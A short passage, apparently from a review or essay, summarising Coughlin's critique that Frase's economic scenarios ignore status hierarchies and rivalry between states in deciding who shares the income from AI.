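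Coughlin found that Frase also omits status and the system of states. Frase sorts people by what they own, but societies also rank them by race, religion or nationality, and these rankings affect who gets help. A rentier elite might pay a comfortable income to people it regarded as its own and nothing to everyone else. Frase also describes a single, generic capitalist society, but in reality one country might share the income from AI equally while its neighbour let a few families keep it. The first country might then lose investment to its neighbour, or have to pay the neighbour's companies for every design it used.
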